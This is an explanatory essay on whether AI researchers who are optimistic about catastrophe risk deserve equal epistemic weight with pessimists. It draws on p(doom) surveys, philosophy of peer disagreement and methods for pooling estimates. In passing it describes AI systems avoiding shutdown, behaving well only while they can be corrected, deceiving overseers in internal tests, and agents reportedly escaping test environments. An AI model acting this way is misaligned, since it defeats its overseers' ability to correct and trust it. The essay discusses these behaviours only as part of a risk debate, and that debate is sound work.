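# Whether Optimistic AI Researchers Are Epistemic Peers on Catastrophe Risk

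## Who disagrees about AI catastrophe, and why their standing matters

People who build and study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it will cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss. Pessimists think catastrophe is very likely if companies keep developing AI as they do now, and a few put the probability at 90% or more. Optimists think it is unlikely, with estimates from effectively zero to roughly 5 or 10%. Some of the optimists are among the most accomplished researchers in the field. This raises the question of whether pessimists may treat the optimists' judgment as less reliable than their own, or must treat optimists as epistemic peers, people whose judgment about catastrophe risk deserves as much trust as their own.

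The dispute is decades old, but it reached a mass audience only in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post drew over 110 million views, and Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him.

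### The ideas behind the dispute

The alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described a solution as a robust guarantee that AI systems will act "towards what we collectively really want over the long-term", as quoted in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Two further ideas explain why a failure might be so harmful. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system need not have humane goals. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, so a system with no hostility towards people could still destroy them as a side effect.

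A person's "p(doom)" is their own estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability.

The best-known statement of the pessimists' case is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. Their core arguments are that training will not reliably instil the goals developers intend, and that methods which work on weak systems may fail on much stronger ones. They support the first with an analogy to evolution, which selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who use contraception and join monasteries, as Scott Alexander explains in his review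 on the blog Astral Codex Ten. They support the second by arguing that a weak system with the wrong goals still does best by behaving well while its developers can correct it, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do once they no longer can.

The reviewer for The Argument, who agrees with about half of the book's case, breaks it into five premises. The book argues at length for three: a superintelligent AI (one that surpasses humans at everything) could destroy humanity, it would almost surely have goals that lead it to do so as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The book leaves two others largely undefended: that developers have no near-term way to build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals, and that waiting for further warning signs makes no sense. Optimists have to reject at least one of these premises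 or doubt that anyone will build a superintelligence, and they differ a good deal over which.

### The range of estimates

Yudkowsky and Soares are near the top of the range. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports that the institute's research scientists believe smarter-than-human AI will bring "an unprecedented catastrophe" if it arrives this decade. Soares told The Times in 2025 that the chance of extinction on the present path is "at least 95%", a remark repeated in reports such as *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025). Alexander found MIRI reluctant to commit to a number, but thought its figure was around 95 to 99%. In September 2026, Soares used milder words in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, calling the death of everyone "the most likely outcome" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques. That phrase would fit an estimate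 of 60% as well as 95%. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, gives a still higher figure of 99.99% in the list that accompanies Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

Most people who work on AI safety give estimates far from these figures. Alexander says that they, himself included, see a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance that AI turns against humanity catastrophically. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize and helped found deep learning, has said 10 to 20%. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader category than extinction.

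The philosopher William MacAskill, who disputed the book's conclusion when it came out, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, giving 1% to 40% as an indication. He puts existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, though he says much depends on what exactly the term means. A takeover also need not mean extinction, since some or all of humanity might survive. MacAskill's estimate of existential risk falls within the optimists' band, but he calls the risk enormously important, so a low estimate need not imply a lack of concern.

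Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, put his estimate at around 5% in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), a long reply to an interview with Yudkowsky. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks the risk is negligible. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the interview, "zero concerns" referred to recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of their test environments. Other sources, including *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), often record LeCun's p(doom) as 0%, but Axios attributes a comparison to him, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", along with the caveat that any guess is a wild one.

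In surveys, the typical researcher's estimate falls near the upper edge of the optimists' band. AI Impacts asked published AI researchers three versions of the extinction question in 2023, and its *FAQ* reports a median of 5% or 10% for each. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites a December 2024 survey with a median of 10% for extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of those researchers answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports an expert median of 10%, but for a less severe event, the death of more than a tenth of the world's people by 2100, and on the condition that AI advances rapidly before 2030. Near-certainty of catastrophe is thus a minority position among AI researchers and, by Alexander's account, among safety specialists too.

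None of these numbers is a measurement, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who doubt the value of such estimates, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that they rest on no validated model or method. Hinton concedes the point about his own estimate. In an interview that Harford (2026) describes in *The problem with P(doom)*, he called 10% "not unreasonable" and added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Alexander's figure fell from about 33% in March 2023, when the SSC Podcast (2023) carried his list of estimates, to under 25% in his review of the book.

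So the difference between 10% and 20% may mean very little. The difference between Soares's 95% and Pope's 5% is much larger. Soares's figure amounts to odds of 19 to 1 in favour of catastrophe and Pope's to 19 to 1 against, so their odds differ by a factor of 361. Loose definitions and rough guessing could explain some of that gap, but hardly all of it.

### Two kinds of optimist

Two people can reach the same low estimate of catastrophe risk from nearly opposite beliefs. The probability of catastrophe is roughly the probability that dangerously capable AI arrives in the period in question, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it does. Someone who gives such AI a 6% chance of arriving and thinks catastrophe is 90% likely if it does will arrive at 5.4%. So will someone who gives it a 90% chance of arriving and thinks catastrophe is 6% likely if it does.

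LeCun's best-known reasons for optimism concern when human-level AI will arrive. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) summarises an April 2026 talk in which he dismissed the idea that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will reach human-level intelligence. He argued that such models cannot predict what their actions will do in the physical world. At the very best, he said, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path. A month later, in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he described current tools as "still not very good at reasoning". If the systems keep improving quickly, as they did over the past year in autonomy, hacking and AI research itself, this reason for a low estimate of catastrophe risk weakens. It also doesn't show that alignment would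 then succeed.

Pope accepts most of what LeCun denies. He expects present methods to keep working and AI to grow steadily more capable. But he rejects the premise that training cannot give such systems acceptable goals, and he expects the difficulties there to be "ordinary engineering challenges". He is an engaged optimist, someone who has studied the pessimists' main arguments and answered them in detail. He did this by responding to Yudkowsky's claims one at a time.

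The division applies to reasons better than to people, because one person can hold both kinds. Park (2026), in the Korean-language report *AI domination of humanity is science fiction*, wrote that LeCun repeated in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that present AI is not clever enough to control humanity. LeCun then gave reasons of the other kind: developers can fine-tune language models to withhold dangerous answers, progress comes gradually across many fields, and with proper safety standards AI development is safer than building jet aircraft. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found a somewhat different split, between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. The tool view could support either sort of optimism, depending on whether its holder thinks that dangerous agents are far off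 or that developers can control them.

Optimists differ in which claim they dispute. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, so someone who only doubts that anyone will soon build superintelligence has not denied it. The reviewer for The Argument takes nearly this position. She would accept that everyone dies if anyone builds a general superintelligence, but would bet that the current projects will fall short of one. Her view counts against a high overall p(doom) but not against the conditional, which Pope does dispute. Assessing these claims also takes different skills, since forecasting what language models will be able to do is not the same as judging whether training will give a very capable system the intended goals.

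### What the optimists' standing would change

Pessimists charge that optimists have never faced the hardest problems of alignment, so their confidence is weak evidence about whether those problems can be solved. Optimists object that pessimists have worked from theory and parable with too little regard for evidence about real AI systems, which would make the pessimists' alarm equally weak evidence.

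*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* makes a version of the pessimists' charge, though its author feels some of the optimism. The author finds the usual case for optimism thin, and complains that pointing out that a current model is nice does not address the worry that long training on extended tasks will produce systems with the wrong goals. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the reverse charge in *unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They looked in the book for evidence and found "vague theoretical arguments" and lengthy analogies. Both charges are about how reliable a group of people is, and either could be fair even if the group it targets turns out to be right.

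Optimists' dissent is evidence against near-certainty of catastrophe, and it is stronger evidence if they are peers. A pessimist at 95% would then have to account for people as well placed as he is who considered the same question and arrived at 5%. Someone has made a serious mistake, and he has no independent reason to think it was the optimists. But a researcher who is calm only because he has never looked at the hard part of the problem would be just as calm if that part were insoluble, so his calm is weak evidence that it can be solved.

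This also matters to outsiders, because few of them can settle the technical question themselves. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls that climate change had always worried him more than AI, but that he knew many very intelligent people disagreed and that he had thought far less about extinction risk from AI than about climate change. He gave their disagreement enough weight to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute and start thinking the matter through. If he had had good reason to discount their views, he could have kept his opinion without doing so.

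Whether the optimists are peers also affects policy, though less than one might expect. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like a nuclear treaty, and they regard lesser measures as far too weak. MacAskill favours pursuing many partial measures at once, which makes sense if the risk is moderate and each measure can reduce it, but very little sense if catastrophe is almost certain. Yet even a 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic action by the standards people apply to aircraft or medicines. Treating the optimists as peers would undermine the case that catastrophe is nearly certain long before it made the risk small enough to ignore.

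Discounting the optimists would not be enough to establish near-certainty of catastrophe, because much of the dissent from that view comes from people who are not optimists. Paul Christiano used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026. He wrote that month that if developers build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could die as a result. Alexander's 2023 list gives 10 to 20% as his last public estimate of the risk. It would be hard to argue that he has never faced the hardest problems.

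## What an epistemic peer is, and how discounting one changes an estimate

Philosophers use two main definitions of an epistemic peer, and an optimist may meet only one of them. They usually credit the term to Gary Gutting, who in a 1982 book on religious belief applied it to people alike in "intelligence, perspicacity, honesty, thoroughness, and other relevant epistemic virtues". Kelly (2006), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, added a condition about evidence. He counts two people as peers on a question if and only if they are equals in their "familiarity with the evidence and arguments which bear on that question" and in "general epistemic virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness, and freedom from bias". Someone who has skimmed the evidence is less familiar with it, in this sense, than someone who has studied it closely, even if both have seen all of it.

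Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defines a peer by the likelihood of error instead. You count someone as your peer on a claim you are about to judge if and only if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Kelly's definition lists the things that make someone a good judge, while Elga's concerns only how often their judgments are right. Elga deliberately based his definition on one person's opinion of another, because evidence about people can mislead. Someone with good reason to think a wise adviser foolish would be reasonable to treat the adviser as foolish.

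Suppose Nadia, a pessimist, and Owen, an optimist, both work on alignment. They have read the same papers with the same care, and each considers the other just as clever, thorough and impartial. On Kelly's definition they are peers. But over five years they have disagreed about twenty predictions of how a model would behave after a change in its training, and Nadia was right about fifteen of them. Unless she has other relevant evidence, she should expect about a 75% chance of being right the next time they disagree on a question of that kind. So Owen is not her peer on Elga's definition. Elga thinks his definition is more natural here, since it would be odd to call someone a peer on a claim while thinking him more likely than you to get it wrong.

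The reverse can happen too. Owen might see experiments inside his company that Nadia never hears about, while Nadia, who owns no shares in an AI company, has less reason to be biased. They would then fail both of Kelly's conditions, but if the two advantages roughly cancelled out, each could still think the other equally likely to be right. Kelly later narrowed the gap between the definitions in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* by describing peers whose track records, if they have any, also suggest that they are about equally reliable.

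The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of peer, and someone with a firm opinion may count the same person as one kind but not the other. Suppose Nadia is 95% confident of catastrophe and has not yet heard Owen's view. They have no track records to compare, but she knows he has read what she has read, so she expects him to agree with her and thinks they are equally likely to judge the risk correctly. That makes him her "likelihood peer". But if asked who would be wrong if Owen turned out to be an optimist, she would say Owen, at odds of 19 to 1, so he is not her "conditional peer". Those odds come directly from her opinion about catastrophe. Elga would reject them, because he wants the odds she would give with her reasoning about catastrophe set aside. Philosophers disagree about whether she has to set it aside.

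### Peers on one question and not on another

On either definition, people are peers with respect to a particular question. Kelly notes that a person's objectivity or thoughtfulness usually varies by domain, and Elga remarks that one might count an adviser as a peer on arithmetic but not on euthanasia. General ability can even be irrelevant. In an example from King (2012), in *Disagreement*, a caddy with a lower IQ than the golfer may be the better judge of which way a short putt will break.

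An estimate of catastrophe risk depends on several questions that call for different skills. One is whether training will give a very capable system the goals its developers intend. Another is whether companies and governments would contain a system that had the wrong goals. A researcher who has trained large networks for twenty years could be Nadia's peer or superior on the first question. But that experience gives him no special insight into how a board of directors would respond to a warning from its own engineers, or how quickly two rival governments could agree to shut a system down. On the second question, he might be less reliable than a historian of industrial accidents. If his overall estimate is low mainly because he trusts institutions to step in, his engineering experience does little to support it.

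None of this explains how Nadia should arrive at a rating. Elga says he has "no substantive answer to offer". He thinks the question is enormous and different for every domain, and compares it to asking when, in general, evidence supports a hypothesis. His theory determines how far an adviser's opinion should move you once you have rated the adviser. It can't settle whether pessimists may downgrade optimists, because that dispute is about the rating itself.

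Other philosophers offer checklists, such as one from Bryan Frances in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that covers ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, attentiveness, biases and intellectual virtues. Two people will seldom match on every item, though their differences may cancel out. The encyclopedia also includes Alvin Goldman's list of what a novice can use to identify an expert: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, what those who assess experts think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. King considers track records the most straightforward way to compare people's reliability, but nobody has one on human extinction. Pessimists and optimists have to judge one another by their records on lesser questions, and they can disagree about which questions are relevant.

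### What to do when a peer disagrees

Suppose Nadia counts Owen as a peer and then learns that he disagrees with her. On the equal weight view, which Elga defends, she should think herself no more likely to be right than he is. The encyclopedia breaks the view into three claims. The first is that a peer's disagreement is a reason to think oneself mistaken. The second is that this reason is as strong as the reason one's own opinion gives for thinking oneself correct. The third, called Independence, is that any reason for discounting the peer must be independent of the disagreement itself.

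In the standard example, from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at mental arithmetic divide a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 each while the other gets $45. Most people agree that each friend should become much less sure of their own figure and give the two figures about equal credence. The friends compromise on how confident to be in each figure, rather than averaging the figures to get $44.

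Elga's full version of the view allows for the circumstances of the disagreement. Nadia should be as confident that she is right as she would have expected to be in a disagreement like this one, before considering her reasoning about the disputed question. Suppose she learns that Owen formed his opinion in an hour on a flight home from a conference. She may favour her own view if she already believed that people do badly under such conditions, because that belief does not depend on her reasoning about catastrophe. The view also applies to people who are not peers. If she expected to be right in 80% of disagreements of this sort, she should now be 80% confident that she is right.

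The other two views are steadfast, since they allow Nadia to hold her ground at least sometimes. On the extra weight view, she should move towards Owen's opinion, but less than halfway, because her own assessment deserves more weight for being hers. Peter van Inwagen has defended a kind of steadfastness by suggesting that a person may have an insight they cannot put into words. Someone who has watched one alignment proposal after another fail might have such an insight into how hard the problem is. The usual reply, which the encyclopedia attributes to Richard Feldman, is that the other person may have private insights too. An engineer who has fixed a hundred badly behaved networks could be just as sure that the next failure will be fixable, and just as unable to explain why.

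Ralph Wedgwood defends giving extra weight to one's own view more directly, arguing that it is rational to have a basic trust in one's own faculties. But self-trust helps only if people can tell when their own reasoning has gone wrong, and Simpson (2013), in *Epistemic Peerhood and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, doubts that they can. He argues that people usually do not notice their mistakes until someone or something else exposes them. Machuca (2024) likewise argues that in real disputes people know too little about their own and their opponents' epistemic standing for self-trust to resolve the disagreement very often.

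On the right-reasons view, which Kelly first defended, the correct response to disagreement depends on who assessed the evidence correctly. Kelly argued that after Nadia hears from Owen, she has her original evidence plus two facts about how it was judged. One is that she, a competent judge, drew one conclusion from it, and the other is that Owen, an equally competent judge, drew the opposite one. These facts cancel out, so she should believe whatever the original evidence supported all along. Critics reply that the fact about herself was already part of her evidence, so she has gained only the fact about Owen, which supports his conclusion. Kelly has since moderated his view, and now holds that even someone who read the evidence correctly should give a dissenting peer some weight, because nobody can tell from the outside who read it correctly.

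Kelly thinks the original evidence matters, not only people's opinions about it. In one of his cases, the evidence supports a 30% credence in a hypothesis, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. If they then settle on 80%, Kelly doubts that their agreement makes 80% reasonable. By the same reasoning, if the evidence about AI supports a low estimate of catastrophe risk, two pessimists at 90% and 99% do not gain good grounds for 95% by agreeing on it. Defenders of the equal weight view answer that averaging was the right response to learning of the disagreement, even though the result still reflected the earlier mistake.

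The right-reasons view gives Nadia and Owen little practical help, since each believes they have read the evidence correctly. It implies that one of them is entitled to keep their original estimate but gives them no way to tell which. Elga also objects that both rivals to the equal weight view would let Nadia conclude that she is the better judge merely by counting how often Owen disagreed with her.

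### Why acknowledged peers are rare

King thinks this debate has little bearing on real disputes, because people rarely disagree with someone they have good reason to consider a peer. For that to happen, the two must really disagree about the same claim, have the same relevant evidence, and be equally disposed to respond to it well. They must also have good reason to think all of this is true.

The first condition is the easiest to meet, but it can still fail in the AI debate. If Nadia uses "doom" to mean extinction on the present course of development, and Owen uses it to mean extinction this century whatever policies governments adopt, both of their estimates could be reasonable.

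King argues that even specialists seldom have the same evidence. He assumes, in his opponents' favor, that only arguments one person can put to another count as evidence. Even then, two philosophers who have published on the same problem for years and discussed it at conferences will know overlapping but not identical sets of arguments. He suggests that an exact match would require them to read the same books, attend the same conferences and spend equal time thinking about the problem. If intuitions and experiences also count as evidence, exact equality is almost impossible, because telling someone about an intuition does not give it to them.

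Equal reliability is hard to establish for similar reasons. Reliability depends on logical skill, care, honesty, practical know-how, and background beliefs about which sources to trust. Two people may learn different things from the same company's safety report if only one of them trusts what companies report about their own safety.

One objection is that this standard is too strict. Kelly himself compares peerhood to height, since people call two friends the same height without measuring them to the millimetre. King answers that a looser standard weakens the case for revising a view when a peer disagrees. He imagines two detectives who share all their evidence except one clue, which only one of them has and which proves the suspect guilty. That detective need not become less confident when the other disagrees, however close to equal they are overall. An AI researcher who knows of an unpublished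 experiment showing that a safety method fails in larger models could be in the same position when disagreeing with a colleague who doesn't.

If King is right, very few optimists are strictly the peers of any pessimist. But this helps pessimists little because, as Simpson points out, the fact that someone is not your equal is no reason to think they are worse than you. Before Nadia may downgrade Owen, she needs an independent reason to think that her unshared evidence is the decisive part, or that her skills are the ones that matter. The encyclopedia compares this to judging people's weights. Hardly any two people weigh exactly the same, but if you cannot tell who is heavier, you should decide as if their weights were equal.

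King similarly argues that in most real disputes people cannot tell who is better placed, and that this uncertainty itself casts doubt on what they believe. He suggests that sceptics develop a principle on which people cannot rationally hold a belief if they know that someone disagrees and have no reason to think themselves more likely to be correct. A pessimist could violate this principle even if the optimists who disagree are not peers.

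A dissenter's opinion can deserve some weight even when there is good reason to discount it. Elga's example is a weather forecaster who has plenty of data but is drunk. Her listeners should neither defer to her completely nor ignore her, because her opinion may carry some information about the weather. On his view, people should defer to an adviser in proportion to how likely they think the adviser is to be right, and an adviser who is "less than a peer" may be anything from slightly worse to useless.

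### What discounting does to a 95% estimate

We can calculate how far Nadia would have to discount Owen to stay near-certain. Her estimate is 95% and his is 5%. The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average. If she gives Owen's estimate a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w, she gets 0.95 × (1 − w) + 0.05 × w = 0.95 − 0.9w. She can think of w as the probability that Owen's estimate is the one to trust.

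The other common method averages the logarithms of the odds. Nadia's odds of catastrophe are 19 to 1, and Owen's are 1 to 19. Averaging their logarithms, with weight w on Owen's, and converting back gives combined odds of 19^(1 − 2w) to 1. This method accounts for the fact that moving from 95% to 99% is a much bigger change than moving from 50% to 54%, because the first multiplies the odds by more than five and the second by less than 1.2.

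| Weight on the optimist | Average of probabilities | Average of log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 25% | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| 10% | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 93.4% |

With equal weights, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds both take Nadia to 50%. If she trusts herself nine times as much as Owen, she ends at 86% by averaging probabilities and about 91% by averaging log-odds. To stay at 90% or above, she would have to trust herself at least 17 times as much as Owen if she averages probabilities, or at least about seven times as much if she averages log-odds.

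So moderately discounting someone's opinion is not enough to preserve near-certainty. If Nadia finds that Owen is somewhat less careful than she is, or knows the literature a little less well, she may lean towards her own view, but she can't stay at 90%. To do that, she would need grounds for thinking his opinion on this question is close to worthless. Owen must discount her opinion just as heavily to stay at 10% or below.

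Both methods give 50% only because 95% and 5% are equally far from 50%. If Owen's estimate were 0.1%, equal weights would give about 48% by averaging probabilities and about 12% by averaging log-odds. When averaging log-odds, any weight on an estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero. A pessimist using this method would therefore first have to ask optimists who report a p(doom) of 0% what small number they really mean.

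The result also depends on which estimates Nadia weights. Suppose she reaches 95% by multiplying a 97% chance that training produces dangerous goals by a 98% chance that nobody contains the resulting system. Owen reaches 5% by multiplying 10% by 50%. If she treats him as a peer only on training, she averages their first figures, keeps her own second figure and gets about 52%. If she treats him as a peer only on containment, she gets about 72%. If she treats him as a peer on both questions and averages each pair of figures separately, she gets about 40%, ten points lower than if she had averaged their final estimates.

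These sums are illustrations. Elga says that the equal weight view does not in general call for averaging, partly because people's abilities differ from issue to issue. He also holds that if someone has been wrong often enough on allied issues, learning that they disagree should make you more confident. Averaging cannot produce that result, because the average of two estimates always lies between them.

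Another approach is to treat dissent as evidence. Nadia asks how much more likely Owen would be to hold his optimistic view if no catastrophe were coming than if one were. If he would be equally likely to hold it either way, she stays at 95%. If he would be three times as likely to hold it if no catastrophe were coming, she divides her odds of 19 to 1 by three, which lowers her estimate to about 86%. A ratio of 2.1 would lower it to about 90%. This assumes that she had not already taken Owen's dissent into account when she arrived at 95%. If she had, lowering her estimate again would count his opinion twice.

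### When many dissenters count for more than one

Nadia disagrees with so many optimists that simply averaging everyone's estimates would settle the matter. If 99 peers all say 5% and she weights all 100 opinions equally, she ends up at about 6%. Elga accepts this consequence for peers who have judged the question independently. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you all get the same answer to a sum, and you get a different one, you should become extremely confident that they are right.

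He attributes the effect to a result associated with the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose that each of 99 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and that their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, because half of them are very unlikely to be wrong at once. But if 98 of them copy the remaining one, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single person. Elga mentions in a footnote that applying the equal weight view to many peers would require adjusting for how independently they reached their conclusions, which he leaves out for simplicity.

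That allowance can be very large, and a standard formula gives its size. When n people's errors all have the same spread and each pair has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 99 optimists count as about nine independent people, and with a correlation of 0.5 they count as about two. If Nadia counted them as two people and gave each the same weight as herself, she would end at 35% instead of 6%. Adding more people eventually stops helping, since at a correlation of 0.1 even a million optimists would count as no more than ten.

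AI researchers' errors could be correlated for several reasons. Some may have picked up the prevailing opinion from their colleagues without thinking much about catastrophe. Others may have worked through the question themselves, but from the same published results. Their separate reasoning protects against one person's mistake, but not against a gap in the results. If nobody has tested alignment methods on systems powerful enough to reveal a problem, everyone who relies on the existing tests will miss it. A survey of how many researchers give low estimates doesn't show how many reached them independently. The same caution applies to agreement among pessimists who learned their arguments from one another.

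Optimists who start from conflicting premises are less likely to share an error. LeCun and Pope, for instance, disagree about how far present methods can go, so at least one of them must be wrong about that. But if LeCun is wrong about it, it does not follow that Pope is wrong about training. A pessimist who wants to discount both therefore needs a separate reason for each.

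## Whether the two sides share the same evidence

Two people are evidentially equal on a question if each has all the evidence on it that the other has. Optimists and pessimists, like most people who disagree, are almost certainly not evidentially equal. A pessimist could cite this difference as a reason not to count an optimist as a peer, but would have to show that the optimist lacks evidence important enough to change the optimist's mind.

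Kornblith (2010) gives a simple case of this kind in *Belief in the Face of Controversy*. Many people believe that the capital of Maine is Portland, but he has just checked a map and knows that it is Augusta. Their disagreement doesn't trouble him, because he can explain their mistake (people tend to assume that a state's capital is its largest city) and knows they would change their minds if they saw the map. Anyone in the AI debate who claims to have better evidence should likewise be able to say what the other side is missing, and expect that supplying it would change their minds.

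### Whether arguments count as evidence

Much of the pessimists' case is reasoning from facts that optimists also accept, so whether the two sides share the same evidence depends partly on whether arguments count as evidence. Suppose Nadia and Owen have both read that current models usually behave well in tests. Nadia, but not Owen, has also come across Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that this is poor evidence about much stronger systems. If arguments count as evidence, Nadia has evidence that Owen lacks. Otherwise, they have the same evidence and she has only thought further about it.

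Van Inwagen (2010), in *We're Right. They're Wrong*, argues that knowing that a claim follows from your evidence is itself a further piece of evidence. He imagines a body of evidence with a contradiction buried so deep that nobody could be expected to notice it. Someone who spots one valid chain of reasoning from that evidence could reasonably accept a claim, while someone who spots another could reasonably reject it. On his view, these two people have different evidence because each knows that a different conclusion follows.

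On the conception King uses, however, an argument is evidence only if its premises don't beg the question against someone who doesn't yet accept the conclusion. An argument that assumed training gives AI systems arbitrary goals would beg the question against Pope, who denies this. An argument that assumed future systems will behave like present ones would beg the question against Yudkowsky.

If arguments count as evidence, pessimists have an advantage over optimists who have never encountered the core arguments. But optimists can easily remove that advantage by reading those arguments, which Yudkowsky and Soares have published. If Owen reads them and his estimate stays at 5%, Nadia can no longer say that he hasn't seen them. She may still think that he read them carelessly or judged them badly, but those complaints are about how he handled the evidence.

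### Published results

A pessimist might say that optimists ignore the published theoretical work on alignment, and an optimist might say that pessimists don't keep up with published experiments on real models. Both claims are easy to test, because whoever makes one can send the other person the paper. It would be fair to keep treating the other person as less than a peer on this ground only if they refused to read it, or if the literature were too large for anyone to catch up on.

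Beginners are more likely than experts to have exactly the same evidence. King observes that two students on the first day of a chemistry course can easily share all their evidence because they have so little. By the same reasoning, two newcomers to AI risk may come closer to having the same evidence than Yudkowsky and LeCun do.

Yet gaps in someone's reading don't by themselves make their estimate too low. If Owen has missed a random fifth of the relevant papers, his estimate will be less precise, but it could be wrong in either direction. To conclude that it is too low, Nadia needs grounds for thinking that the missing papers mostly favour her side. She might have such grounds if he reads only what his own company publishes, and he might have similar grounds if she reads only what MIRI recommends.

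### Unpublished evidence from AI companies

Evidence from inside AI companies is harder to share. An engineer who has seen a model deceive its overseers in an internal test could be like the detective in King's example, who alone holds the decisive clue. But she could equally have seen the deception disappear after a small change in training. Private evidence can support either side, and if she has promised confidentiality, nobody outside the company can check which side hers supports.

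Optimists inside the companies may have private evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares, who work outside them, lack. But not everyone with inside access is optimistic. Hubinger and Coxon have both worked at Anthropic, and both are publicly alarmed. If the company's internal evidence clearly showed that the risk was small, we would expect its safety researchers to have noticed.

In the introduction to the essay collection *Disagreement*, Feldman and Warfield (2010) describe a similar uncertainty between two weather forecasters who are usually equally good but disagree about the weekend. Each realises that either of them may have information the other lacks. In the AI debate, it seems reasonable for an insider who holds a decisive unpublished result to discount outsiders on the question it answers. It also seems reasonable for an outsider who knows only that insiders have seen more to give them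 extra weight on how current models behave. But insiders disagree with one another about catastrophe, so he can't use their access to decide whom to believe about that.

Even a decisive result about present models would settle only part of the dispute. Suppose an engineer knows that her company can reliably remove deceptive behaviour from its present models. That would be excellent evidence about those models, but the two sides disagree about whether it would also be good evidence about a system far more capable than its developers.

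### Insights that nobody can put into words

Van Inwagen came to his idea of an inexpressible insight through his long disagreement with the philosopher David Lewis about whether free will is compatible with determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. They discussed and corresponded about it at length, and van Inwagen is certain that Lewis understood every argument he knew. He would not say that either of them was irrational.

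But the uniqueness thesis says that a body of evidence justifies exactly one attitude towards any claim. If that is right and the two men had the same evidence, at least one of them was irrational. Van Inwagen could escape this conclusion by supposing that he had such an insight, and so had some evidence that Lewis lacked. He points out that people seem to have such evidence in ordinary life. He can sometimes tell that his wife is angry when nobody else can, without being able to explain how, and mathematicians are often sure of a theorem before they can prove it.

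The hunches in these examples are credible because people can check them. Van Inwagen's wife can tell him whether he was right, and the mathematicians often find their proofs. An alignment researcher can test hunches about today's models with experiments, but nobody can yet check a hunch about superintelligence. This weakens a pessimist's sense that alignment is nearly hopeless as much as an optimist's sense that the problems will prove manageable.

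Van Inwagen finds it tempting to think he has a special insight his opponents lack, but hard to believe. He would need such an insight for each of the many philosophical views he holds that able colleagues reject. If a single quirk of his brain supplied them all, he would be claiming to have a better mind than his opponents. If a different quirk supplied each one, it would be an extraordinary coincidence that he had them all. A pessimist who relied on private insight about training, timelines and the behaviour of governments would have the same difficulty. Van Inwagen admits that he can neither give up his disputed beliefs nor answer the argument against them.

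An insight of this kind might entitle the person who has it to keep some confidence, but it is a poor reason to downgrade the other side, because an onlooker has no way to assess it.

### An experiment in pooling evidence

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) is the best test so far of what happens when the two sides share their evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the study in April and May 2023, bringing together eleven people who were concerned about AI and eleven sceptics. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, general forecasters with unusually accurate records, and the other two were domain experts.

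Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Every two weeks, each participant had a one-to-one call with someone from the other group, and the two tried to summarise each other's views. The rest of the discussion took place on an online forum.

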